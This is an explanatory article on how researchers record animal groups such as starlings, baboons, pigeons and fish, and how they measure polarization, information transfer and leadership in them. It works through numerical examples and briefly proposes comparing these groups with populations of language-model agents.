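# How Collective Computation Is Measured in Animal Groups, and What Carries Over to Groups of AI Agents

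## How animal groups are recorded, and the basic quantities

Collective behaviour is any coordinated pattern that many individuals produce, whether or not the pattern solves a problem. Examples include schooling fish, marching locusts and the starlings that gather over Rome on winter evenings. The starlings return from the countryside about an hour before sunset and circle above the roost before they settle in the trees. A single flock may hold several thousand birds. Every so often they all change direction within a few seconds, usually with no falcon in sight, and no bird can direct the rest.

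Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings*, filmed 12 flocks as they turned. For each pair of birds, they found the time shift that best matched the two birds' records of sideways acceleration, and took it as the delay between their turns. They used these delays to work out the order in which the birds turned. The first few birds to turn were close together, in both large and small flocks. The new heading then passed from bird to bird at 10 to 20 metres per second and hardly weakened as it spread. Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks*, found that the turns started near one of the tips of the flock's long axis, where birds deviate from the common heading much more often than birds elsewhere. A few deviating birds at the edge can therefore turn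 a flock, provided that neighbours respond to each other.

Collective computation occurs when interactions among a group's members turn scattered information into a group-level output that the members or the group can use. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a situation and chooses an action or message. Researchers have begun to compare populations of these agents with animal groups because in both, many members act on partial information and influence one another, and testing one member does not show what the group will do.

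### Four kinds of record

Most measurements of moving groups start from trajectories, the recorded positions of each animal over time. Nobody had trajectories for large flocks until the late 2000s. Earlier three-dimensional studies covered a few tens of animals at most, because people had to match the images of each animal by hand. *The STARFLAG handbook on collective animal behaviour* (Cavagna, Giardina and colleagues, 2008) explains how STARFLAG, a European project on starlings, used stereo photography to get past this limit.

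Two cameras, 25 metres apart on a roof, photograph the flock at the same instant. Each bird appears at a slightly different place in the two pictures, and the size of this shift gives the bird's distance. For parallel cameras the shift in pixels is s = fd/z, where f is the focal length (also in pixels), d the distance between the cameras and z the distance to the bird. With STARFLAG's lenses, a bird 100 metres away shifts by about 1,080 pixels, and a one-pixel error in the shift changes the calculated distance by about 9 centimetres. The distance error grows with the square of the distance, so it is four times as large at 200 metres.

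Matching each dot in the left picture to the same bird's dot in the right one is harder, because starlings at that range look like identical dark dots. The match for each dot must lie on a particular line in the other picture, but in a flock of 2,000 birds that line still leaves 100 to 200 candidates. STARFLAG added a third camera 2.5 metres from one of the first two. This gives a second line, and usually fewer than five candidates lie near the point where the two lines cross.

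Several errors remain. *An empirical study of large, naturally occurring starling flocks* (2008) reports that, in tests at 100 metres, the error was under 4 centimetres for the spacing between two targets a metre apart and under 92 centimetres for their distance from the cameras. A slight misalignment of the cameras shifts neighbouring birds by nearly the same amount, so it barely changes their spacing but distorts the shape of the flock. Lenses also distort the image near its borders, and the cameras fire up to 10 milliseconds apart, in which time a starling flies about 10 centimetres. Birds that overlap in a picture merge into one blob, which software then has to split. On average the project reconstructed 88% of the birds in a flock, and it lost more when linking one frame to the next. *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks* (Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues, 2009) could match 77% of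 birds between frames a tenth of a second apart. Over an interval that short, a position error of a few centimetres produces a velocity error of a few tenths of a metre per second.

Fixed cameras also can't keep a flock in view for more than two or three seconds when it flies straight. In *Spin-Waves without Spin-Waves*, Cavagna, Cimino and colleagues (2025) used motorized cameras that follow the birds, and recorded for up to 12.5 seconds.

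In a laboratory, one overhead video camera is enough to record animals swimming in a shallow tank or walking in a flat arena. The main difficulty is then telling the animals apart over time, rather than measuring depth. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Animal Tracking for Behavioral Analysis* (Takahashi and Azechi, 2026) defines an occlusion as something hiding all or part of an animal from the camera. An occlusion often leads to an identity switch, an error in which two animals come out of an encounter with their labels exchanged. These errors accumulate when a program only follows each animal from frame to frame.

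The tracking program idtracker.ai instead learns to tell animals apart by their appearance, without human labels. *New idtracker.ai rethinks multi-animal tracking as a representation learning problem* (Torrents, Costa and de Polavieja, 2026) describes the latest version. An animal's track is unbroken between two crossings, so any two images from that stretch must show the same individual. Two images from different stretches that overlap in time must show different individuals. The program uses these pairs to train a neural network to place images of the same animal close together and images of different animals far apart, until the images form one cluster per animal. On 33 videos of flies, zebrafish and mice, mean identity accuracy was 99.8%, including crossings. Accuracy fell when less than about a quarter of the arena was visible.

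An average like that can still mislead because the mistakes are not spread evenly. Takahashi and Azechi point out that tracking is often least reliable while animals touch or crowd together, which is when much of their social behaviour takes place. How much a switch matters depends on the question. If two fish trade labels, the average heading of the school stays the same, but a claim that one fish follows another is no longer valid.

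Researchers track animals that range over kilometres with GPS receivers on collars or, for birds, in small backpacks. *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement* describes tracking a troop of 46 wild olive baboons in Kenya. The team trapped 33 of them, left seven uncollared because they were too small, and obtained tracks of 25 animals, with one position per second in daylight for 14 days. Collars that the team fixed one metre apart had an average relative error of 0.26 metres. Errors in absolute position are larger. *Baboon travel progressions as a "social spandrel" in collective animal behaviour* reports that collars on chacma baboons in South Africa were accurate to within 5 metres. *Impact of Habitat-Specific GPS Positional Error on Detection of Movement Scales* reports a mean error under 5 metres for deer in New York State,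 with more scatter under denser tree canopy. Receivers close to each other tend to share part of their error, so the distance between two neighbours is more reliable than the location of either.

The other weakness of GPS is gaps in the data. *Lightweight GPS-Tags, One Giant Leap for Wildlife Tracking* cites a review of 35 articles in which receivers obtained a position in 94.8% of attempts when stationary, but in only 69.3% when worn by an animal. Receivers also occasionally report a position kilometres from the true one. Cleaning the data cannot supply tracks for animals that have none, so their influence on the others goes unrecorded. In the Kenyan troop, 21 of the 46 animals had no track, because 20 wore no collar and one collar failed almost at once.

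The oldest kind of record is a handwritten log of social events, in which observers note who threatened or chased whom, when, and how it ended. In the South African study, observers noted displacements, chases and aggressive displays in which one baboon clearly submitted, and used these notes to calculate a dominance rank between 0 and 1 for each animal. They recorded encounters when they happened to notice them. Observers working this way are more likely to record loud fights in the open than quiet ones in the bushes, and a blank in the log may mean either that nothing happened or that nobody was looking. Two observers may also disagree on what counts as a threat. Even so, a log includes the outcomes of encounters, which trajectories do not.

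### Polarization and velocity fluctuations

The simplest summary of a moving group is its polarization, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how closely the members' headings agree. To compute it, replace each animal's velocity **v**ᵢ by an arrow of length 1 in the same direction, add up the arrows of all N animals, and divide the length of the sum by N:

Φ = (1/N) · | Σ **v**ᵢ / |**v**ᵢ| |

If three animals head north and one heads east, their unit arrows add up to an arrow reaching 3 units north and 1 unit east. Its length is √(3² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.16, and dividing by 4, the number of animals, gives a polarization of 0.79. If two headed north and two south, the arrows would cancel and the polarization would be 0.

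Even when animals choose their headings at random on a plane, the group's score averages about 0.09 for 100 animals and about 0.45 for four. A score of 0.79 is therefore weak evidence of coordination among four animals but overwhelming evidence among 100. The 24 starling flocks studied by Cavagna and colleagues, which ranged from 122 to 4,268 birds, averaged 0.96.

High polarization alone does not show how a group stays aligned. The same study argues that a group in which everyone copies one leader is just as well aligned as one in which everyone copies their neighbours. The two groups react differently, however. If a predator startles one follower in the first group, the others carry on because they attend only to the leader. In the second group, a startled animal's swerve can spread.

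For this reason researchers subtract the common motion and study what remains. A member's velocity fluctuation is its velocity minus the group's mean velocity. If the four animals above each move at 1 metre per second, their mean velocity is 0.25 metres per second east and 0.75 north. Each of the three northbound animals then has a fluctuation of 0.25 west and 0.25 north, and the eastbound one has a fluctuation of 0.75 east and 0.75 south. The four fluctuations sum to zero, as they do in any group. In a well-aligned flock the fluctuations are small compared with the velocities, so a measurement error that hardly affects the polarization can be larger than the fluctuations themselves. They are still useful for detecting influence, because if birds far apart deviate in the same way at the same moment, something connects them. The correlation length is the distance over which such agreement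 lasts.

### Entropy and mutual information

Polarization works for headings. Many other things that animals do, such as turning left or right at a fork, call for a measure that does not depend on geometry, and information theory provides one. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. If outcome x occurs with probability p(x), the entropy is

H = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If an animal turns left half the time and right half the time, the entropy of its turn direction is 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. The entropy is 0.47 bits if it turns left nine times out of ten, and 0 bits if it always turns left.

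Mutual information measures how much knowing one animal's turn reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is the sum of the two animals' entropies minus the entropy of the pair: I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B). Suppose two animals each turn left or right with equal probability. If they turn independently, the pair has four equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If they always turn alike, only left-left and right-right occur, so the pair has an entropy of 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Between these extremes, mutual information does not rise evenly with agreement. If the animals turn alike three times out of four, it is only 0.19 bits.

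Two animals that always turn in opposite directions also share 1 bit of mutual information, because either turn reveals the other. Two that both always turn left share 0 bits, because there was no uncertainty to remove. Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show which animal influenced the other, or whether both reacted to the same hawk. Transfer entropy, a related measure that takes the order of events into account, gives some indication of direction. Short records inflate estimates of mutual information. After only ten observed turns, two independent animals will appear to share slightly less than 0.1 bits on average.

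### The Vicsek model

These quantities describe what a group does but don't explain it. The standard starting point for an explanation is a simulation that Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues introduced in 1995 in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. In this self-propelled particle model, each moving unit adjusts its heading to those of its neighbours, with some noise.

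1. Scatter N points over a square whose opposite edges connect, so that a point leaving on the right re-enters on the left. Give every point the same speed and a random heading.
2. For each point, take the average heading of all points within a fixed radius, itself included.
3. Add a random error to that average, drawn evenly from −η/2 to +η/2. The number η is the noise.
4. Move every point one step along its new heading, and return to step 2.

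The points have no leader, goal or memory. When the noise is at its maximum of 2π, every heading is random at every step and the group as a whole goes nowhere. As Vicsek and colleagues lowered the noise, the points began to move together in a direction that the rules did not favour. At a density of 0.4 points per unit of area (where the unit of length is the radius in step 2), this happened at a noise level η of about 2.9, which means errors of up to 83 degrees to either side. The points can align despite such large errors, even though a point in a randomly scattered population of this density has on average little more than one other within the radius, because they keep changing neighbours as they move, which spreads a heading much farther than the radius. Raising the density at constant noise also produces order.

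A phase transition is this kind of change, in which a system moves from one state to another as some condition crosses a threshold, as when water freezes. The number that distinguishes the two states is called an order parameter. Here it is the polarization, which is near 0 when the noise is above the threshold and rises towards 1 as the noise falls below it. In the 1995 simulations it rose from zero without a jump, roughly as (η_c − η)^0.45, where η_c is the threshold. Physicists have argued about that result since. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) defends the smooth onset with simulations of up to 131,044 slow-moving points, against others who hold that the polarization jumps in large enough systems. Observing groups of a few hundred animals could hardly settle whether the onset is smooth, because any threshold is blurred in groups that small.

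Susceptibility, the third term biologists borrowed from this branch of physics, measures how strongly the whole group responds to a small push. When noise is far below the threshold, neighbours pull a deviating member back into line. When noise is far above it, the deviation is lost in the noise. A small deviation can spread furthest between these extremes, at what physicists call a critical point. *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (de Lamo, Miguel and Pastor-Satorras, 2026) reviews the hypothesis that animal groups operate near such a point and gain sensitivity from it, which remains disputed.

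Researchers can rarely disturb a flock experimentally, so they often estimate its susceptibility from how much the order parameter fluctuates on its own. In many physical systems, larger spontaneous fluctuations go with a stronger response to disturbance, but this may not hold for starlings. Attanasi and colleagues show that if birds only aligned with their neighbours, a new heading would spread through the flock like heat, taking four times as long to travel twice as far and weakening as it went. In filmed turns, the new heading travelled at a constant speed. A theory in which birds also resist sudden changes in how sharply they curve reproduces this, but it predicts that small waves should also travel through a flock in ordinary flight. Cavagna and colleagues looked for these waves in their longer recordings of nine flocks and found none. They propose that a starling largely ignores small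 misalignments among its neighbours and reacts sharply to large ones. If so, a flock's fluctuations in ordinary flight are a poor guide to how it will respond to a falcon.

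## When a group computes and when it only moves together

Starlings in a flock and points in a Vicsek simulation can be equally well aligned, although the points have nothing to find out or decide. Alignment alone therefore does not make a group's behaviour a computation. Researchers have given three main accounts of what does: one starts from the members' needs, one from the operations of a computer, and one from the quality of decisions.

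### Slow variables that members act on

Jessica Flack, an evolutionary biologist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her collaborator David Krakauer start from the problem that many events in a social group are fast and erratic, which makes them hard for members to predict. The outcome of one fight, for example, depends partly on passing circumstances, so it is a poor guide to the next. An animal can predict better if it coarse-grains, that is, replaces many detailed events with a few summary variables. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, Flack (2017) compares such a summary to temperature, a single number that reflects the average motion of countless particles and predicts what a gas will do better than the speed of any one particle does.

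Flack uses the term endogenous coarse-graining for cases where the members of a system form a summary of it themselves and adjust their behaviour to that summary. The temperature of a gas is a summary that scientists use, but it is not endogenous in this sense because the particles don't use it. In Flack's main example, macaques signal submission to group members they expect to lose to, and the network of signals summarizes who can win fights. The summary has to change more slowly than the events behind it, or it would be out of date before the members could act on it.

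In Quanta Magazine's 2017 interview *How Nature Solves Problems Through Computation*, Flack divides collective computation into two phases. Members gather information more or less independently, and then they pool it until they roughly agree. She sees the same sequence in the neurons of a macaque judging which way dots on a screen are moving. Early on, researchers needed data from many neurons to predict the monkey's choice, but near the moment of decision they could predict it as well from any one neuron as from any number of them.

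Lee, Daniels and colleagues (2014), in *Capturing collective conflict dynamics with sparse social circuits*, set conditions for calling a group property the output of a computation. Its value must affect the group or its members. It must result from a coordinated sequence of interactions in which members follow strategies, and it must settle soon enough to matter to the animals. They define the input as the members that carry out the strategies. Other researchers would more naturally call the members' evidence the input, so a study has to state which definition it uses.

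*Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* (2020) applies this account to 47 spider monkeys in Yucatán, which split into subgroups and rejoin as they forage. Over two years, observers followed one subgroup at a time and recorded who was in it every 20 minutes, for a total of 5,780 records. The researchers estimated how much one monkey's presence changed the chance that another would be there at the next count, compared with shuffled records. They treated these influences as the input and the distribution of subgroup sizes as the output. They then compared the output with the supply of fruit, since a subgroup too large for the trees in season leaves some members hungry.

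### Storage, transfer and modification

A general-purpose computer has to store information, move it and combine it. In *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008), Joseph Lizier, Mikhail Prokopenko and Albert Zomaya measure each of these operations in bits, for any set of units whose successive states have been recorded.

Storage is the information in a unit's own past that helps to predict its next state:

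A(X) = I(X's past ; X's next state)

A fish that tends to keep turning the same way stores information in this sense, but one that never changes direction stores 0 bits, because its direction is certain even without knowing its past.

Transfer is what another unit adds to the prediction once the first unit's own past is already in use. Its measure is the transfer entropy:

T(Y→X) = H(X's next state | X's past) − H(X's next state | X's past, Y's past)

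Here H(a | b) is the entropy remaining in a when b is known. If the formula left out X's own past, two fish circling a tank independently could appear to inform each other.

Modification is the combination of information from several sources into something new. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) contrasts it with retrieving or moving information from a single source. Suppose an animal moves if exactly one of its two neighbours has just moved, and otherwise stays still. If each neighbour moves half the time, independently, then knowing what one neighbour did gives 0 bits of information about whether the animal will move, but knowing what both did gives 1 bit.

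All three measures can be calculated for single moments as well as on average, and at a single moment storage or transfer can be negative. This happens when a source is misleading, as when an animal turns although its past movement made going straight more likely. Lizier and colleagues detect modification by adding the storage to the transfer from each source, measured separately. They treat a negative total as a sign of modification, because it means that the sources were misleading when taken one at a time. They concede that this sum counts some information twice and call it a heuristic. Modification is therefore the hardest of the three operations to measure, although it is the closest to what people usually mean by computing.

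They tried the measures on cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update at once by a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In some automata, small patterns called gliders travel across a regular background. At one point in a glider's path, a cell's next value had a probability of 0.25 given the cell's own history. Including the value of the neighbour on the side the glider came from raised the probability to 1, a transfer of about 2 bits. Storage was high in the regular background and in stationary patterns, and signs of modification appeared mainly where gliders collided.

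One of these automata has a recognizable task, which is to turn the whole row to 1s if most cells start as 1, and to 0s otherwise. Other researchers had bred its rule for this task by artificial selection. Each cell updates using only its own value and those of three neighbours on either side, so no cell can count the whole row. Blocks of 1s and 0s form where one value is locally common, a checkerboard pattern spreads slowly from where they meet, and collisions between the moving boundaries determine which block expands. By these measures, the blocks store information, the moving boundaries transfer it and the collisions modify it.

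Wang, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying and Tracing Information Cascades in Swarms*, measured information storage and transfer in simulated animals that avoid close neighbours, align with those farther off and approach the most distant. Storage peaked as the swarm became coordinated, and transfer peaked later, in waves that crossed the swarm. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) compares these waves to gliders in cellular automata, except that headings and speeds carry the information instead of cell values. Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, found a similar pattern in 455 U-turns by groups of five real tetras in a ring-shaped tank. Fish that had already turned helped predict what a turning fish would do, while those that had not yet turned were misleading.

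Lizier and colleagues do not claim that their measures reveal what a system computes, and a large number of bits does not mean the result is useful. In rule 22, an automaton that looks disordered, a cell transfers an average of 0.19 bits per step to its right-hand neighbour. The average is 0.07 bits in rule 110, which mathematicians have proved can carry out any computation. Rule 110 differs from rule 22 in that its transfer is concentrated in coherent moving patterns.

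### Better decisions, and four questions

Iain Couzin, who studies animal groups at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, looks for collective cognition in decisions, especially those that a group makes better than its members would alone. The institute's *Collective Decision-Making* reports that members with no strong preference can keep an opinionated minority from dominating, and so return control to the majority, even though they contribute no information about the options. It also reports that a small group is often more accurate than a large one, because animals close together see and smell much the same things.

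Defining collective computation as doing better than the group's members would be too strict, because a group that combines its members' information badly has still combined it. Accuracy is more useful as a measure of how well a group computes, and it applies only where some answers are better than others.

The three accounts suggest four questions for any study. What is the input? What is the output? Does interaction among the members produce the output? Does any member, or the group as a whole, use the output? To answer the third question, researchers need to identify something that carries the interaction and that someone could block or alter. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) names pheromone as the carrier for ants on a trail and sound as the carrier for an audience that starts clapping in unison.

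| Case | Input | Output | Does interaction produce it? | Does anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People open umbrellas in rain | Rain that each person feels | Many open umbrellas | No | Each person uses only their own |
| A magnet orders as it cools | Random directions of its atoms | A shared direction | Yes | No atom does |
| A herd follows one leader | What the leader knows | The herd's direction | It only passes the leader's choice on | Yes |
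| A flock dodges a falcon | A falcon that a few birds see | A turn by the whole flock | Yes | Yes, to escape |
| A colony picks the better nest | What separate scouts found | One site | Yes | Yes, the colony moves in |

The umbrella example shows how easily a common cause can be mistaken for interaction. Suppose it rains or stays dry at random each minute, and one person opens or closes an umbrella at once while another does so a minute later. The first person's umbrella then predicts the second's perfectly, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit, although neither person has looked at the other. It drops to 0 if the calculation also includes the rain, but only a researcher who knows about the rain can include it. Crosato and colleagues stress that transfer entropy measures the information an observer gains, which may reflect a common cause.

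The magnet is harder to exclude, because its atoms do interact. Physicists study it with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. Barnett, Lizier and colleagues, in *Information flow in a kinetic ising model peaks in the disordered phase*, found that information transfer across the whole grid is greatest while the model is still too hot to order. Brown, Bossomaier and Barnett (2018), in *Information flow in finite flocks*, ran Vicsek simulations of 1,000 points and found no such peak for slow-moving points observed over long periods. Transfer stayed roughly constant from the onset of order down to almost no noise, where it was about 0.72 bits. Each point keeps correcting its small deviations from its neighbours, and these corrections shrink in proportion to the noise, so the number of bits barely changes. A simulated flock that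 flies steadily, with nothing to decide, therefore transfers about as much information per step as one that is about to break up.

Information transfer occurs in magnets as well as in computing groups, so the difference lies in whether the members use the information. No atom estimates the magnet's overall direction or benefits from it. An engineer can store a bit in that direction, but the user of the bit is then outside the magnet.

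Kim, Valentini and colleagues (2021), in *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives*, suspect that living and non-living groups differ in degree, and that information measures may help locate the difference. In their example, 100 simulated agents choose between two sites. When each agent adopts the majority opinion among five neighbours, the group agrees sooner but picks the better site less often than when each copies one neighbour at random. Agents receive more information from their neighbours, as measured by transfer entropy, when agreement takes longer. Transfer entropy can therefore help distinguish two mechanisms that lead to similar outcomes, but it does not measure whether the outcome is useful to anyone.

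### Order and response

Cavagna and colleagues argue that order is the wrong sign of self-organization, in which order comes from local rules and not from central control. Their central example is a herd with one leader. It can be as well aligned as a group whose members copy their neighbours, but when a startled follower swerves, the swerve does not spread through the herd. They conclude that collective response is the mark of self-organization.

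They compare the spread of a response to the game of telephone. Each player whispers a phrase only to the next, but the phrase may pass through many players before it is garbled, depending on how clearly each one speaks. If a response fades before it has crossed the group, distant parts of the group react independently.

The argument holds only when some members notice a disturbance and others do not. People in a crowd can all respond to rain without interacting, and a herd that follows a leader can escape a lion if the leader sees it. A proper test would be to disturb an animal other than the leader and record what the rest do. Cavagna and colleagues inferred their starlings' capacity to respond from how the birds' deviations were related, without disturbing the flock. Responding to a disturbance is not sufficient for computation, since a magnet near its critical temperature also reacts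 strongly to a small push.

If collective computation means turning scattered information into a group-level output, the herd led by one animal does not compute its direction, because that animal already knew it. But real leaders may be less independent than they look. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of *Temnothorax* ants in which one leads the other to a possible nest. Transfer entropy indicated that the leader controls where the pair turns, while the follower, which touches the leader to make it go on, controls when the pair moves.

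The flock and the falcon are a less clear case than the table suggests. If one bird's swerve passes from neighbour to neighbour, the flock has transferred information without combining any. It computes in a fuller sense if each bird weighs the movements of several others, so that one bird's swerve dies out but a few simultaneous swerves spread. The nest-choosing colony is the clearest of the five cases because its scouts hold different evidence and the choice depends on how the colony combines it.

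### The objection that everything computes

A sceptic can reply that these distinctions are arbitrary, because one can describe any physical process as a computation. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle popularised versions of this argument. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and if someone labels those states as the steps of adding 2 and 3, the stone has added them under that labelling. Measuring information does not answer the objection. Lizier and colleagues treat an automaton's path to its final pattern as an "intrinsic" computation even when it solves no problem anyone has set, and by that standard a magnet computes its final state as it cools.

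Intervention rules out the stone, because the labels fit only what happened and can't be used to predict what the stone would have done with 4 and 3. An experimenter can predict that a colony's choice will change if the better of two nest sites is made worse, and can then check. Recordings alone can't show what an intervention would do because, as Wang and colleagues point out, how well one animal's state predicts another's next move is different from how much changing the first animal would alter the second. But intervention doesn't rule out the magnet, which also changes predictably when someone heats it or applies a field.

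The reply from use, which follows from Flack's account, does exclude it. If members adjust their behaviour to a summary that they formed together, the summary is part of how the group works as well as part of a scientist's description. But use comes in degrees. Flack allows for a weak form, in which only a few members respond to the summary and their estimates of it may be poor. In the strong form, nearly all members use the summary, they largely agree on its value, and it predicts what the group will do. Flack's conditions describe a range more than a sharp line, so a sceptic may fairly ask where in that range computing begins.

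A computation can also go wrong, unlike a physical process such as a stone warming up. The majority-finding automaton gives the right answer in more than 70% of trials and fails in the rest. To judge whether an animal group has the right answer, Flack proposes comparing its result with the one an observer with perfect information would reach. A group can rely on a misleading summary for a long time if the summary changes slowly enough, though she expects it to fail eventually.

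This reply is weakest on the standard of correctness. The people who bred the automaton set its standard, but for animals the standard has to come from what evolution or learning has favoured, which researchers can misjudge. In the spider monkey study, the researchers could adjust the simulated influences so that subgroup sizes matched the fruit supply better than the real ones did. They attribute the gap to a mix of measurement error, constraints on the monkeys and slow adaptation. Subgroups may also serve purposes besides feeding, in which case some of the apparent error is not error.

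Computation in this sense does not require a group mind or group agency. The majority-finding automaton computes even though its cells have no minds, so computation is not evidence of a shared mind in animal groups either, though Cavagna and colleagues write that such groups often seem to react "as if of one mind". In Flack's account, the members perceive the pattern and act, while the pattern itself does nothing. Calling a group an agent means that the group itself has goals and pursues them. That claim would need further evidence, such as the group finding a new route to the same end when someone blocks the usual one.

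## Inferring who leads from movement records

Polarization measures how well a group is aligned, but not who influences whom. Researchers try to infer influence from timing. If one bird regularly turns a moment before another, the second may be following the first. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (Garland, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018) defines leadership as an unequal capacity to affect where other members go. This definition covers a sheepdog driving sheep from behind as well as a bird at the front of a flock, so position alone can't identify a leader.

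### Directional correlation delay in pigeons

Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted homing pigeons with 16-gram GPS loggers that recorded five positions per second. Flocks of up to ten birds made 11 flights around their loft and four flights home from about 14 kilometres away. The positions were accurate to only 1 or 2 metres, which was too coarse to show exactly how the birds were arranged. The loggers recorded changes of direction much more accurately, so the method for inferring who leads uses only directions.

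1. Smooth each track, and represent each bird's direction at every moment by an arrow **v** of length 1.
2. For birds i and j, choose a delay τ, and compare i's direction at time t with j's direction at time t + τ. Multiplying the two arrows (the dot product) gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Average this number over the flight: C(τ) = ⟨ **v**ᵢ(t) · **v**ⱼ(t + τ) ⟩.
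4. Repeat for many delays, positive and negative, and find the one with the highest average. If it is positive, j tends to take up i's direction later, and i counts as the leader of the pair.
5. If the highest average exceeds a chosen threshold, draw an arrow from leader to follower.

Suppose bird A turns from north to east at 10.0 seconds and bird B makes the same turn at 10.4 seconds. Shifting B's record back by 0.4 seconds makes the two match, so the correlation peaks at a delay of 0.4 seconds and A is the leader. One such turn could be a coincidence, but a delay that holds over a whole flight is less likely to be one. Flights around the loft lasted 12 minutes on average, which gives about 3,600 positions per bird.

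With a threshold of 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees, 63% of pairs had a clear leader, and followers lagged by 0.37 seconds on average. The pairs also formed a hierarchy. In 12 of 15 flights there were no loops, in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, and random networks almost never had so few. High-ranking birds tended to fly near the front. Ranks around the loft had a correlation of 0.80 with ranks on the way home.

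Nagy and colleagues later compared leadership with dominance in a flock of ten pigeons. According to the review *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), the pecking order and the leadership network were fundamentally different, so a bird that won contests over food did not necessarily lead the flock.

Leadership rank shows which pigeons turn first, but most of the evidence suggests that it does not show which ones know the way best. The hierarchy therefore does not seem to give better information more weight. When Nagy and colleagues released nine of the birds alone, their ranks had no statistically clear relation to how directly they flew home. *Robustness of flight leadership relations in pigeons* (2016) describes an experiment on three flocks in which some birds received extra solo training. The trained birds became more efficient navigators but did not reliably rise in rank. In *Lack of experience-based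 stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016) built flocks in which half the birds knew the release site and half had never flown from it, and found that experience did not separate leaders from followers.

The hierarchy may also be less strict than the arrows suggest. Xu, Dieck Kattas and Small (2011), in *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons*, reanalysed the same flights and found that, in addition to the hierarchy, birds influenced each other in both directions. The two results are compatible, because a single best delay per pair shows only which bird leads on balance. Nagy and colleagues write that a bird's role fluctuates and that the ranking appears only in the average.

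### Pulls and anchors in baboons

Baboons on the ground stop, wander and turn back, so a single time delay describes their movement poorly. In *Shared decision-making drives collective movement in wild baboons*, Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues (2015) instead searched the Kenyan troop's tracks for episodes in which one animal got another to follow it.

The procedure tracks the distance between two animals over time. If the distance grows mainly because A walks away from B, this counts as an attempt by A to lead, whether or not A meant to. If B then closes the gap, the attempt is called a pull. If A comes back instead, the attempt is called an anchor. *Compromise or choose* (Papageorgiou, Nyaguthii and Farine, 2024), which repeated the analysis on vulturine guineafowl, gives the thresholds used for the baboons. The distance had to change by at least 5 metres, which excludes most GPS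 noise, and one of the two animals had to do clearly more of the moving. Because the method counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, researchers can study what makes an attempt succeed.

Several animals often try to lead the same baboon at once. The researchers grouped attempts that overlapped in time. To measure how well the initiators agreed, they applied the polarization formula to arrows pointing from the potential follower towards each initiator. The result is 1 for two initiators in the same direction, 0.71 for two at right angles and 0 for two in opposite directions.

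Baboons were more likely to follow when several initiators moved in the same direction, and they did not preferentially follow dominant animals. When two initiators went different ways, a follower compromised by heading between them if the angle was small and chose one of them if it was large. The switch came between 72 and 96 degrees. When one direction had at least three more initiators than the other, followers chose the larger side about 80% of the time. Simulations by Couzin had predicted both the switch from compromise to choice and the preference for the majority.

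The researchers looked at the directions followers took at each angle of disagreement to see whether they compromised between the initiators or chose one. Directions would form a single cluster midway between the initiators if followers compromised, or two clusters, one toward each initiator, if they chose. An average would hide this difference, because the directions of followers who split evenly between left and right also average out to the middle.

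The guineafowl results, from two groups and 502,253 pulls and anchors, were similar. The switch came between 78 and 130 degrees in the larger group and at about 117 in the smaller one, which supplied much less data. For the birds to choose the majority 80% of the time, it needed a lead of eight or nine initiators in the larger group and four or five in the smaller. These were bigger majorities than the baboons needed. Males had slightly more influence than females. When one male and one female pulled in different directions and the follower chose between them, it followed the male about 55% of the time. Dominance made no difference within either sex.

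This result held up in a second species under almost the same analysis, which is unusual for a field result. It is less certain what the pulls represent. Papageorgiou and colleagues note that many are small decisions, such as which way to go round a tree, and that the method would miss an animal that influences when the group leaves instead of where it goes. A shared goal can also look like a pull. If two baboons want to reach the same fig tree and one sets off first, the second seems to follow it. *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure* (Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues, 2017), a later study of the same species, reports that habitat does affect where baboons go.

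### Transfer entropy and the fish that turn first

Directional correlation detects only followers that copy the leader's direction. It misses a fish that stops whenever its neighbour swerves left or right, even though that fish is responding strongly. Transfer entropy can detect both kinds of response, because it measures only how much the leader's past improves a prediction of the follower's movement made from the follower's own past.

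Suppose the leader turns left or right at random at every step, and one step later the follower copies that turn 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. The follower's past turns don't help predict its next one, so its next turn has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the leader's last turn reduces that entropy to 0.47 bits. The transfer entropy from leader to follower is the difference, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from follower to leader is 0, because the follower's past turns don't help predict the leader's random turns.

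The local transfer entropy gives the value from a leader L to a follower F at a single moment:

t(L→F) = log₂ [ p(F's next state | F's past, L's past) / p(F's next state | F's past) ]

In the example, each time the follower copies the leader, the local value is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. Each time it does the opposite, the value is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, which is negative because a prediction based on the leader would have been worse than one that ignored it. Weighted by how often each happens, the two values average 0.53 bits.

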